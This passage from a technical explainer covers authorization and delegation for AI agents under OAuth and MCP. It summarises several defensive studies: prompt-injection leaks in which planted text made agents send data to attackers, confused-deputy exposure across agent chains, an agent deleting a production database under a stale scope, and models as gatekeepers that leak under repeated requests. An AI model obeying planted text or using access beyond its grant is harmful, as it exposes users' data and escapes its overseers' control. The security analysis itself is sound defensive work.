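| Approval for this record | `insufficient_authorization` (draft) | Ana, by approving the record |
| Ana's own right to the record | not found | The document's owner |
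| The assistant's approval | closed to agent | The company |

Consent can enlarge only $S$. Asking Ana to approve access to a document she isn't allowed to read would achieve nothing and confirm that the document exists. The service should therefore check her right to the record before it offers an approval that depends on it.

Model Context Protocol rules allow the required scopes to depend on a call's arguments, so checking a scope too early can reveal information about a document. Suppose the store required an extra scope, `documents.confidential`, for some contracts and tested it before Ana's rights. She would then learn that 9001 is confidential by requesting it. The store can test `documents.read` early, since every read needs it, but it must confirm Ana's right to a document before testing any scope that depends on that document.

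The draft adds an error for calls that lack record-level approval. Zehavi told a standards meeting in Vienna that OAuth had no agreed reply for this case. With the new error, the service returns the exact `authorization_details` that the client needs, such as a payment of 100 euros to a given account. The client sends these to the authorization server, the user approves them, and the client repeats the call. Zehavi advises services to keep sensitive data out of the reply and to use opaque labels for details such as account numbers.

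The client needs to limit retries, or an agent could keep sending Ana approval pages. Zehavi recommends trying once with a token the client already holds and once with a new token, then reporting the failure. MCP sets a looser limit of "no more than a few times" for missing scopes.

Software doesn't always offer the approval. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes a user who had to log out completely to grant one more scope. This is only one report about one version, but it shows why developers are tempted to request every scope at the first login, which makes $S$ as large as possible.

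Granting an agent more scope also does not confirm each action it later takes. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent calling `delete_production_database` with a scope the user approved three hours earlier. The call goes through because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. MCP has no standard reply that means "wait until a person confirms", so a service that wants confirmation before deletions has to build that step itself. It should show Ana the name of the record it is about to delete.

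## How do the user's rights reach a second agent or another company?

So far one agent has made every call, and the company's own login system has usually issued the tokens. Suppose Ana asks the assistant whether the supplier delivered on the dates set in contract 7412. The document store holds some of the delivery notes, and the logistics team has a delivery agent that can interpret them. The carrier, an outside firm with its own MCP server and authorization server, holds the remaining records. Each call has to identify Ana as the user who asked, and somebody has to decide whether these agents may act for her.

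### Consent that names the agent

An ordinary OAuth consent screen asks Ana to approve an application, and the login system records her answer under that application's `client_id`. But one application can run many agents. If the chat page offers five, her approval covers all five, including the contract assistant and the agent that books travel. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, gives this as one reason not to treat a `client_id` as the identity of the acting agent.

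Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a remedy in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. When the chat page sends Ana to the login system, it identifies the agent in a new parameter, `requested_actor`:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=<the chat page>
  &requested_actor=<the contract assistant>
  &scope=documents.read
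```

The login system can then ask Ana whether the contract assistant in particular may read documents for her. After she agrees, the chat page trades the one-time code for a token and adds the agent's own token:

```
grant_type=authorization_code
&code=<the one-time code>
&actor_token=<the contract assistant's own token>
```

The `actor_token` authenticates the agent, so the travel agent can't use an approval that Ana gave to the contract assistant. Senarath and Dissanayaka also wanted the access token to record the chain from the user through the application to the agent. The process could start with a refusal, so that Ana would see the consent page only after the document store had rejected a call.

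The draft went through three versions between May and August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026 without another. Keycloak has implemented a similar idea in its delegation feature, which shows Ana a consent screen for a named delegate.

Consent of this kind is more exact, but Ana has to judge something she can't inspect. She sees the name "Contract Assistant", and its developer can change the model, instructions and tools behind that name the next day. She would also see more consent screens, because five agents and twelve outside services make 60 pairs to approve.

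### Signing in once for every outside service

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization instead removes the consent screens. It builds on single sign-on, in which employees log in to outside services with their company account. The company's login system acts as the identity provider, which confirms the employee's identity to the outside service. The carrier already lets Ana log in to its website this way.

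Model Context Protocol's documentation describes the flow, and Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, specify the messages underneath:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the company's login system. The assistant receives and keeps an ID token, a signed statement that Ana logged in to this application.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the login system and asks for a grant addressed to the carrier.
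3. The login system checks the administrator's policy, which can depend on Ana's groups, her role and conditions on her login. It either refuses or issues the grant, called an ID-JAG after the title of the draft.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the carrier's authorization server, along with its own credentials there.
5. The carrier's authorization server validates the grant, finds Ana's account and issues an access token.
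6. The assistant calls the carrier's MCP server with that token.

The request in step 2 is a token exchange with a new type of output:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=auth.carrier.example
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&resource=mcp.carrier.example
&scope=shipments.read
&subject_token=<Ana's ID token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
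```

The ID-JAG decodes to:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "auth.carrier.example",
  "client_id": "assistant-at-carrier",
  "resource": "mcp.carrier.example",
  "scope": "shipments.read",
  "jti": "c41e",
  "iat": 1796378640,
  "exp": 1796378940
}
```

The grant's audience is an authorization server, so the carrier's MCP server should reject it. The carrier's authorization server must check that `aud` contains only its own identifier and that `client_id` matches the client making the request. A thief who copied the grant would therefore also need the assistant's credentials at the carrier. Because this protection depends on those credentials, Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for clients that can keep their credentials secret, and direct other clients to ordinary consent.

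The carrier then issues a token of its own:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.carrier.example",
  "sub": "user-5518",
  "aud": "mcp.carrier.example",
  "client_id": "assistant-at-carrier",
  "scope": "shipments.read"
}
```

The subject is now the carrier's own number for Ana. The carrier finds it from the identifier in the grant or, for accounts that existed before the company adopted the scheme, from her email address. Model Context Protocol's documentation recommends relying on the identifier first, which is wise because a company may give a departed employee's address to a new employee, and the carrier could then connect the new employee to the old account.

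The carrier never receives a list of Ana's rights. The grant contains her identity and the scope her company allows, and the carrier applies the rights it has given to user 5518. If that user is allowed to see 300 shipments, the carrier's MCP server still has to check every shipment number the model writes. The carrier can also refuse the grant or issue a narrower token.

### What the company gains and Ana gives up

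If the company has 400 employees and each approves 12 outside services, that makes 4,800 approvals, and the security team controls none of them. With the extension, administrators set 12 policies instead. Carleton, who announced the extension, adds that interactive approval let employees connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, which is harder when nobody has to pick an account. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* argues from consent fatigue, in which people who see constant prompts approve them without reading.

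In return, Ana no longer decides service by service whether an agent may act for her. Once an administrator enables the carrier for the purchasing group, the assistant can read shipments in her name, or book them if the policy includes that scope. This is reasonable for company data, since the company is responsible for it. But the carrier's log will show Ana's account, and she may have to explain a booking made by an agent she never approved.

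The policy identifies the agent no better than the old consent screen did. The `client_id` in the grant identifies the application's registration at the carrier. A client may send an `actor_token`, but Parecki and colleagues don't define what the identity provider does with it or whether an `act` field appears in the grant. They warn that a client could combine Ana's genuine token with an unrelated actor's token to obtain a grant that overstates the actor's authority. Aaron Parecki told the OAuth Working Group that an April 2026 revision removed language discouraging actor tokens. A later draft can therefore supply the missing rules.

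According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, a company that revokes an employee's access at the identity provider cuts it off at once in every MCP client. That is true of new tokens. The carrier issued the token the assistant already holds, and Ana's company can't cancel it. If the grant lasts for a time $J$ and the carrier's token for a time $A$, the assistant could obtain a grant just before the company disables Ana's account, redeem it at the last moment, and keep calling the carrier for up to

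$$J + A$$

In one of Parecki and colleagues' examples, the grant lasts 5 minutes and the access token 24 hours, so the delay could reach 24 hours and 5 minutes. With a ten-minute access token, it would be at most 15 minutes. The draft advises the carrier not to issue refresh tokens, so the assistant has to return to the company's login system for each new grant, where the policy is applied again. A company can also warn the carrier through the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which lets services tell each other at once that somebody has revoked a session or changed a credential (DeCock, 2026, *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*).

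When MCP's maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic had built it into Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft had added it to Visual Studio Code. Servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase also supported it, and Slack was working on support. The official *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)* includes a function that requests the ID-JAG. In September 2026, Keycloak's support for the carrier's side was experimental and not recommended for production, and its code for issuing grants was still under review.

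### Ana's request through two agents

Inside the company, the assistant asks the delivery agent for the dates on which the goods arrived. It exchanges Ana's login token for one that the delivery agent will accept:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "delivery-agent",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "scope": "deliveries.ask",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The delivery agent decides to read delivery note 6120 in the document store. It sends the token above to the login system as the subject token, with its own token as the actor token, and gets this one:

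```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "client_id": "delivery-agent",
  "scope": "documents.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

Ana is still the subject, so the store looks up her 120 documents and refuses a note she couldn't open herself. This protection works across any number of hops, as long as each exchange keeps the subject and the last service checks the subject's permissions. The nested `act` field records that the assistant passed the request on.

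The limits on each agent survive less well. The company approved the assistant for its 300 contracts, 45 of which Ana may read. Suppose it approved the delivery agent for 2,000 delivery notes and invoices, and Ana may read 60 of those. The delivery agent is the current actor in the store's token, so under the current-actor rule the store tests only the delivery agent's limit. The assistant can then reach this much of Ana's material:

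| Route | Ana's documents within reach |
|---|---|
| The assistant reads from the store | 45 |
| The assistant asks the delivery agent | 60 |
| Both routes together | 105 |

The company kept those 60 documents from the assistant, but their text can still reach the assistant through the delivery agent's answer. The delivery agent is then a confused deputy for the assistant, but not for Ana.

If every agent in the chain needed the right to the document, the delivery agent could read nothing for the assistant, because the 300 contracts and the 2,000 notes have no document in common. A specialist agent is useful because it can reach things its caller can't. When the company lets the assistant call the delivery agent, it has to accept that the assistant will see whatever comes back. The company can reduce the exposure by programming the delivery agent to return dates instead of documents, or by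 having the login system refuse the exchange for some pairs of agents.

The nested entries are also weaker evidence than they look. McGuinness points out that the signature on a token comes from its latest issuer, and that listing an earlier actor inside the token doesn't independently authenticate that actor. This hardly matters within the company, where one login system issued both tokens, but a second company would have to trust the first company's record of the earlier actors. The token also doesn't record what the assistant asked the delivery agent. The assistant's model wrote that question, and Ana may never have seen it.

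### From the second agent to the carrier

If the delivery agent now needs the carrier's records, it can't repeat the ID-JAG procedure. The login system must check that the ID token in the request was issued to the client presenting it. Ana never signed in to the delivery agent, so it has no such ID token, only an access token for her.

Parecki and colleagues based their draft on a more general one, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster et al., 2026). According to DeCock, a client goes to its own authorization server, exchanges its token for a short-lived grant, and redeems that grant at the other company's server. The delivery agent could start from its access token this way if the login system and the carrier both support the general scheme. Otherwise the assistant, which Ana did sign in to, can fetch the carrier's records itself and pass them on.

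Each further company needs a new grant. If the carrier had to ask a customs broker, it could not use the same ID-JAG at the broker's authorization server, because Parecki and colleagues forbid it. In the general scheme by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, the parties repeat the protocol each time a request passes to another company. The broker would then depend on the carrier's statement about Ana, and the carrier on her company's.

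An agent this far from Ana has no screen on which to ask her anything. DeCock describes a new draft for this situation, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, using the example of an agent about to send a $5,000 wire transfer. The bank refuses the call and returns a signed description of the transfer. The agent passes the description back to the application the user is sitting at, which sends it to the authorization server. That server gets approval from the right person, who might be the user or a compliance officer, and issues a token for that transfer only. Because the bank signed the description, no agent along the way can present a $5,000 transfer as a $50 one. The draft is at an early stage, but it would add a reply that MCP lacks, meaning "wait until a person confirms".

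### Does token exchange leave a record of the chain?

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes a new protocol for agents, the Agent Identity Protocol. One reason Prakash gives is that token exchange, the existing method, produces a new token with "no record of the original authorization chain".

The delivery agent's token for the store is a counterexample. The token exchange standard defines its nested `act` field, which lists the assistant and the delivery agent in order. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) correctly describes token exchange as issuing a downstream token that records the delegation chain.

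Prakash's claim fits many deployments. Impersonation tokens have no `act` field, and neither do tokens from Entra's on-behalf-of flow. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) makes the more precise point that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain across successive exchanges. One server may therefore keep the assistant's entry, and the next may drop it without breaking any rule. Prakash's second objection, that only the authorization server can narrow a token, is sound.

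### Transaction tokens

The OAuth Working Group has been developing transaction tokens since 2023. According to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, transaction tokens carry the identities of the user and the calling program, along with the context of the request, through a chain of calls within one trusted domain. DeCock says this context includes who started the transaction, its purpose and its parameters.

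The parameters of a bank transfer come from a form, but Ana's request is a sentence, so a program would first have to turn "did they deliver on time?" into a supplier and a range of dates. If it could, the document store could refuse to return another supplier's delivery note, even though Ana is allowed to read it, and the check wouldn't depend on which agent was calling.

The transaction token mustn't leave the company, because it contains details of the company's internal systems. DeCock describes a proposed profile in which the company's authorization server takes in the token, removes what the carrier doesn't need to see and issues a grant. This protects the company, but the carrier may have no record of the two agents, in which case investigators would have to compare both firms' logs. Prakash also objects that a variant designed for agents has no rule for narrowing authority, so a later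 service receives as much authority as the one that called it.

### A common form for the list of actors

McGuinness's actor profile keeps the nested `act` field and adds rules for it. Under the profile, the field in the store's token would look like this:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "delivery-agent",
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant",
    "iss": "login.example",
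    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The `iss` field is required here because two companies may both have an agent called `assistant`. The `sub_profile` field gives the kind of actor, so a carrier could refuse bookings by AI agents without keeping a list of every customer's agents. If `sub_profile` is missing, a service with rules based on the kind of actor must treat the actor as unclassified and should apply its stricter policy.

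An authorization server that adds an actor must not drop earlier ones. If the chain of actors would be longer than the server allows, the server must reject the request rather than shorten it. McGuinness recommends that systems spanning several companies accept at least four actors. Ana's request has two, or three if an MCP server sits in front of the store.

Under the profile, each company still decides for itself whether a given agent may act for a given user. The profile also doesn't make earlier entries any more trustworthy. McGuinness has written two companion drafts to strengthen trust in those entries. In one, each issuer adds a signed receipt for the hop it recorded, and in the other, each actor signs its own participation. Krishnan and colleagues propose six variants, which differ in whether recipients can verify the chain and how much of it they see.

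### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

With token exchange, the assistant has to call the login system each time it wants a narrower token. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions without that call, and nobody can remove them. They rely on a shared secret, though, so any service that can verify a macaroon can also forge one. Biscuit, a newer format that also lets holders narrow tokens, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which a service can verify without being able to produce them.

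Prakash builds on Biscuit. The token is a list of signed blocks. The system acting for the user signs the first, and each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that identifies the next agent, states a purpose and sets tighter limits. In Prakash's walkthrough, a person's system grants an orchestrating agent the search and email tools and 500 cents. The orchestrator passes on only the search tool and 100 cents to a specialist, and the search server checks every block before it answers. If $R_0$ is the set of rights in the first block and $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the limits that later agents added, the token permits

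$$R_0 \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_k$$

This would let the assistant's code restrict the token to delivery notes from one supplier before handing it to the delivery agent, without calling the login system or showing Ana another approval page. The system would still need to check her rights, because the formula has no term for what Ana may read. If $R_0$ covers documents that she may not open, any narrower token can still cover some of them.

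Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attacks, 100 in each of six categories, and it rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens rejected four of the categories. They failed on delegation beyond a set depth and on delegation without a stated purpose, but only the new protocol has rules against these, so the comparison was bound to favour it. Any non-empty text satisfies the purpose rule. The protocol adds little delay. With two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749.

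The budget caps each token separately and keeps no running total, so an orchestrator with 500 cents could give ten agents 500 cents each, authorizing 5,000 cents in all. Prakash leaves control of total spending to the program that runs the agents. Stolen tokens remain usable until they expire, and Prakash recommends a lifetime of under an hour. A store built for OAuth tokens would have to add support for the new format before accepting these tokens.

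| | Transaction tokens | Actor profile | Holder-narrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the token for the next hop | The company's token service | An authorization server | The delegating agent |
| Who vouches for earlier agents | The token service | The latest issuer | Each agent, by signature |
| Must each hop narrow the rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it cross to another company? | Only after an exchange at the border | Yes, if the companies trust each other's issuers | Yes, if the other company accepts the first signer's key |

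### A gap analysis of multi-agent systems

Dantuluri and Sundi, in a paper dated 31 August 2026, asked how far current tools would confine an agent whose model an attacker controls completely. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent. They derived eight requirements from these threats, including a traceable chain back to a human, rights that only narrow at each hop, tokens bound to their holder, and authorization decisions made outside the model.

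The paper also examines three agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules. The LangGraph test ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model. The CrewAI and AutoGen findings come from inspecting the code that runs tools, and the MCP findings come from reading the July 2026 specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, so developers have to add the missing checks. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

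MCP did better because its tokens are short-lived and valid for one server, but it has no rule that each hop must narrow the rights. The ratings need some caution because Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the two ratings disagree on key rotation, revocation and audit. They describe the standards ratings as their own reading of the specifications and invite others to check them.

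They also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a token with narrower permissions, bound to the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call itself. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The broker withstood 11 planned attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

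The 1.5 is just the average size of the tasks the researchers gave the sub-agent, so the result confirms that the program enforces its rule. The tests used no live model. As the researchers expected and reported, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity, the credential that proves which program is calling, got through. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker. The tests measure only whether an agent stays within the grant it received. A grant of all 10,000 documents, narrowed to the one document Ana may not read, would pass every test.

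### Which drafts have the working group behind them

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. DeCock reports more than 70 individual drafts aimed at the OAuth Working Group. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussion in the group doesn't mean acceptance. Adoption by the working group is a step beyond discussion, and approval by the IETF's steering group is a much bigger one.

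| Draft | Standing | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining between companies | Working group | Final public review from April 2026; the steering group approved it in summer 2026, on track to become a Proposed Standard |
| ID-JAG | Working group | Version of 21 May 2026, due to lapse on 22 November unless renewed |
| Transaction tokens | Working group | Adopted in November 2023; version of 2 March 2026 |
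| On-behalf-of authorization for AI agents | Individual | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| Actor profile | Individual | First version, 30 April 2026, due to lapse on 1 November unless renewed |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual | Version of 15 June 2026, due to lapse on 17 December |
| Transaction tokens across companies | Individual | Two revisions in summer 2026 |
| Transaction authorization challenge | Individual | Submitted in summer 2026 |

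The dates for identity chaining and the adoption of transaction tokens come from two IETF records, a review log and a 2023 announcement. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports that at least one open-source program already implements both.

The drafts in the table that would name the agent, or prove which agents handled a request, are all individual submissions. A company that needs either function today has to agree on a private convention with each partner. MCP's maintainers call the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension stable, but the ID-JAG messages it depends on can still change before the IETF publishes them.

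## What if there is no single user behind the call?

On Friday, Ana asks the assistant to check for new delivery notes from the supplier every Monday at 07:00 for the next sixteen weeks and send her a summary each time. Her login token will expire long before the first Monday, and she won't be at her desk at 07:00 to log in again.

### Access while the user is away

A refresh token lets the assistant get new access tokens without her. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the standard for logging in through OAuth, defines a scope for requesting one, called `offline_access`. The assistant adds it when it sends Ana's browser to the login system (the other fields stay as before):

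```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=<the assistant>
  &scope=openid documents.use offline_access
  &prompt=consent
```

The last line normally has to be there, because the login system must always obtain consent before it issues a refresh token for offline use. A consent that Ana gave earlier isn't always sufficient. On Monday the assistant authenticates to the login system and sends:

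```
grant_type=refresh_token
&refresh_token=<the stored refresh token>
&scope=documents.use
```

The login system checks that it issued this refresh token to this client, then returns an access token with Ana as its subject. The MCP server exchanges that access token for a store token, and the store looks up Ana's rights as it does when she is at her desk.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added rules for refresh tokens, which let a client renew its access without a new login. A client may request the `offline_access` scope if the login system lists it, but must not assume that it will receive a refresh token. MCP servers should not ask for the scope, since a server never needs the client's refresh token. According to MCP's *OIDC refresh token guidance*, without a common rule some users would have to log in constantly, and some login systems would give refresh tokens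 to clients that can't store them safely. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects the change to agents, which may keep working long after the user's last interaction.

Sixteen Monday runs of ten minutes need less than three hours of access in total, but the grant stays open for 2,688 hours. A thief who copies the refresh token can't use it without the assistant's secret. Somebody who breaks into the assistant gets both, along with the refresh tokens of everyone else who has set up a job, including people who haven't logged in for weeks.

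The grant can also grow without anyone approving it, because a refresh token fixes the scope but not the list of documents. If Ana becomes head of purchasing in January and can then read 2,000 documents, the Monday job can read them too, although she approved it when she could read 120. Because an MCP client's scopes also accumulate, the assistant should ask for only `documents.use` at each refresh, as in the request above. The company can also give every grant an end date and cancel grants when somebody changes jobs.

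### Asking the user on another device

Suppose that one Monday the assistant finds an amended contract from the supplier that must be signed by noon. Ana never approved signing, and she is on a train.

Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, usually called CIBA, specify how a client can ask for approval without a browser. Their examples include a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer at the counter. The assistant contacts the login system directly:

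```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Authorization: Basic <the assistant's identifier and secret>

scope=openid documents.sign
&id_token_hint=<an ID token from Ana's earlier login>
&binding_message=K7QF
&requested_expiry=600
```

The request must contain exactly one hint that identifies the user. An expired ID token can still serve, because it is only used to identify the person to ask. The login system immediately returns a request identifier, an expiry time and a minimum interval between status checks. It then contacts Ana's phone, where she logs in and approves or refuses the request.

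The client registers in advance for one of three ways to learn the result. In poll mode it checks repeatedly, by default no more than once every five seconds, and gets the error `authorization_pending` until Ana answers. In ping mode the login system notifies the client, which then collects the token. In push mode the login system sends the token itself, so the company must make sure the receiving address belongs to the client. If Ana refuses, the client gets `access_denied`, and if she doesn't answer in time, it gets `expired_token`. The assistant should treat both as a refusal.

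Two of CIBA's protections assume that the user is present at the client as well as at her phone. The binding message is a short code that both devices display so that the user can match the prompt on her phone to the transaction in front of her. Ana has only the phone, and she can't learn anything about the contract from "K7QF". The optional user code is a secret that the user gives the client before it may send a prompt, which stops strangers from flooding her phone. The client must not store this code and has to ask for it every time, which is impossible when she is away.

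The specification allows extensions to add parameters, so a login system could accept the structured `authorization_details` here and show Ana which contract she is approving. Without this or a similar mechanism, she approves signing contracts in general, and the model still chooses which one to sign.

Otsuka and colleagues judge that consent through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. At twenty seconds per approval, a task with a hundred calls would take 33 minutes of Ana's attention. But CIBA works well for one signature a month.

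### When the user loses access or leaves

If Ana loses access to one document during the sixteen weeks, the store refuses the next call for it. The job can continue with the other documents, but the summary should include a warning that it may be incomplete. Otherwise, if a delivery note is missing, Ana may think the delivery never arrived.

If she leaves the company, the whole job should stop. The login system disables her account and revokes the refresh token, and the next refresh fails with `invalid_grant`. Access tokens already issued may last a few minutes longer, and each outside service has to revoke its own tokens.

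When Ana's token fails, the program should report the failure to her manager, who can assign the job to a colleague. The colleague then approves the job and supplies their own rights. The program should not retry with the assistant's own account to make the job more reliable, because that would turn the assistant into a confused deputy just when the company has withdrawn Ana's rights. Any approval request still waiting on Ana's phone should lapse too.

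Sometimes the manager will find that the job never really belonged to Ana.

### Work that belongs to no one user

A monthly report of spending by department, for example, might read the same six tables each time and save the result in a folder for the finance team. If it ran with Ana's rights, the database might return only the rows she can see, and the totals would be wrong. A new owner with different rights would get different totals, and the report would fail when the owner left.

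When there is no single user behind a call, a service identity is the better choice. ZITADEL's *AI Agent Identity*, from a company that sells identity software, distinguishes a machine process with a fixed job from software acting on a person's behalf, and places agents in the latter group. It accepts a service account for an agent only if no other program uses the account. Organizations often don't meet this condition. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

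The account also needs to be narrow. Google's tutorial *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity* shows how to build a customer service agent whose identity can read one dataset in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The agent can't read the administrators' audit logs, whatever anyone asks it. But the limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so an agent open to the public would also need to check whose orders each customer may see.

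The spending report avoids that problem only as long as nobody can choose what it reads. Its account should be able to read only six tables and write to only one folder. Everyone who can open the folder must be entitled to see what the report contains. Permission to edit the job's instructions should be as hard to get as permission to read the tables, because an editor could make the job copy out any data it can reach. If the developer adds a chat box so that staff can ask questions about the same tables, the job now has requesting users, and the service has to check their permissions.

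A service identity has nobody to ask when it lacks a scope. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client acting for a user should try to obtain the missing scope, while a client acting on its own behalf may either try or abort. Aborting is safer, since an unattended job that unexpectedly needs more access has probably gone wrong. The log should still make the call traceable to a person. Under the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on agent identity, an agent may act for a user or a system, and in both cases the audit trail should record on whose behalf it acted.

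### One agent, four servers

A single agent may need several of these arrangements at once. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) works through the example of an agent that serves a company's employees and calls four MCP servers. Employees log in through Microsoft Entra, and the agent runs on Google's cloud.

| Server | Whose rights the call uses | Where the credential comes from |
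|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The employee's | The application's backend gets an on-behalf-of token and passes it to the agent with the query |
| Company email | Those of the employee who approves the message | The agent only proposes a message; after approval, the backend gets a token from the approver's login and sends it |
| BigQuery | The agent's own | Google's identity for that agent |
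| An outside vendor's ticketing system | The employee's | A Google service keeps the vendor's token after the employee consents at the vendor |

In the email arrangement, the agent never holds a mail token, so text planted in a document can make it propose a bad message but not send one. The approver still has to read the message, and that review is a weaker safeguard than a permission check but a stronger one than the model's judgement.

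Stevens gives two reasons for using the agent's own identity at BigQuery. The first, which also applied to the spending report, is that the tasks read a fixed set of tables. The second is that the employees have Entra accounts but no Google ones, so limiting rows to what each employee may see would take extra integration work. Because employees with different rights all reach the tables through one identity, the tables should hold only what every employee who uses the agent may see.

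The design is a worked example rather than a test, and it comes from Sakura Sky, a consultancy that sells cloud and security services. Stevens acknowledges that an attacker who took over the backend, or registered an extra credential for it, could impersonate recently active employees when calling the documents and email servers. The protection for documents also depends on the documents server enforcing the store's access rules.

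### When several people read the answer

Suppose Ana now asks her question in a chat channel she shares with colleagues. The store checks her rights and returns a contract she may read, and the assistant posts a summary to the whole channel. Every check succeeds, but a colleague without permission to read the contract learns its terms.

Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells an example from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer's agent answers a junior analyst in a Slack channel and reveals the chief executive's salary. Kolhe proposes that the service find out who will see the answer before it retrieves anything, and retrieve only what all of them may read. For a channel with $n$ members, the single-user overlap gains a term for each member:

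$$E = U_1 \cap U_2 \cap \dots \cap U_n \cap S \cap L$$

The $U$ terms are the members' rights. $S$ (the token's scope) and $L$ (the assistant's limit of 300 contracts) are the same as before. Suppose the legal director may read all 300 contracts, Ana 45 of them, Ben in logistics 18 of Ana's 45, and Dan, a trainee, 3 of Ben's 18. A guest from another firm may read none.

| Who is in the channel | Contracts the assistant may use | Share of Ana's 45 |
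|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 100% |
| Ana and the legal director | 45 | 100% |
| Ana, the legal director and Ben | 18 | 40% |
| The same people and Dan | 3 | 7% |
| The same people and the guest | 0 | 0% |

The least privileged member limits what the assistant can read for everyone. With Ben in the channel, the legal director can reach 18 contracts through the assistant instead of 300, and with Dan only 3. The loss is greater for questions that need several documents. Ana's 45 contracts make 14,190 different sets of three, and with Ben in the channel the assistant could compare only 816 of those sets in full, about 6%. Real channels should lose less, because people who work on the same project tend to have access to the same files. But a company-wide channel, or one with an outside guest, would leave the assistant with almost nothing to read.

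Without the rule, a question from Ana could show Ben any of 27 contracts that he isn't allowed to read, and a question from the legal director could show him any of 282. The rule closes this gap but makes the assistant less useful. The assistant can reduce that loss by posting what everyone may read and sending Ana the rest privately, or by posting a link, so that the store checks each person who opens it. A link also works for people who join the channel later and read its history, because the store checks them when they open it, while a calculation made before retrieval can't include them.

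Kolhe works on AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and Okta's version of the essay adds a section on the company's products for calculating such overlaps. Neither version estimates how many useful answers the rule would block. Kolhe supports the rule with four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, in software from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, and argues that nobody checked the recipients in these cases. But the rule would not have prevented the Microsoft and Salesforce leaks. In both, planted text made an agent leak data to an attacker while it was working for one employee. That employee was the only intended reader, so the overlap would have been the employee's full permissions.

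### Could the model decide what each person may see?

One alternative is to let the model read everything and tell each person only what they may know. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested 26 models as gatekeepers of protected information such as a salary database. Some simulated users had permission, and some of those without it falsely claimed to have it. Each model received one score out of 100 for keeping the information from people without permission, and another for helping the people who had it.

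GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, because it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude-Sonnet-5 was more useful, at 84.1, but leaked more, scoring 91.1 for privacy. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9. Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on, with Claude-Sonnet-5 dropping from 99.7 at the start to 91.1 by the tenth round. Newer models may well score higher, but if a model that controls access weakens under repeated requests, an attacker can keep asking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such leaks to training, because most models learn from conversations with one user and never learn to track which information belongs to whom.

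Yang and colleagues conclude that a shared assistant needs authorization checks outside the model, which supports half of Kolhe's proposal. But each of their simulated users had a private session, so they didn't test an answer that everyone reads at once, and their results can't show how well the overlap rule works in a channel.

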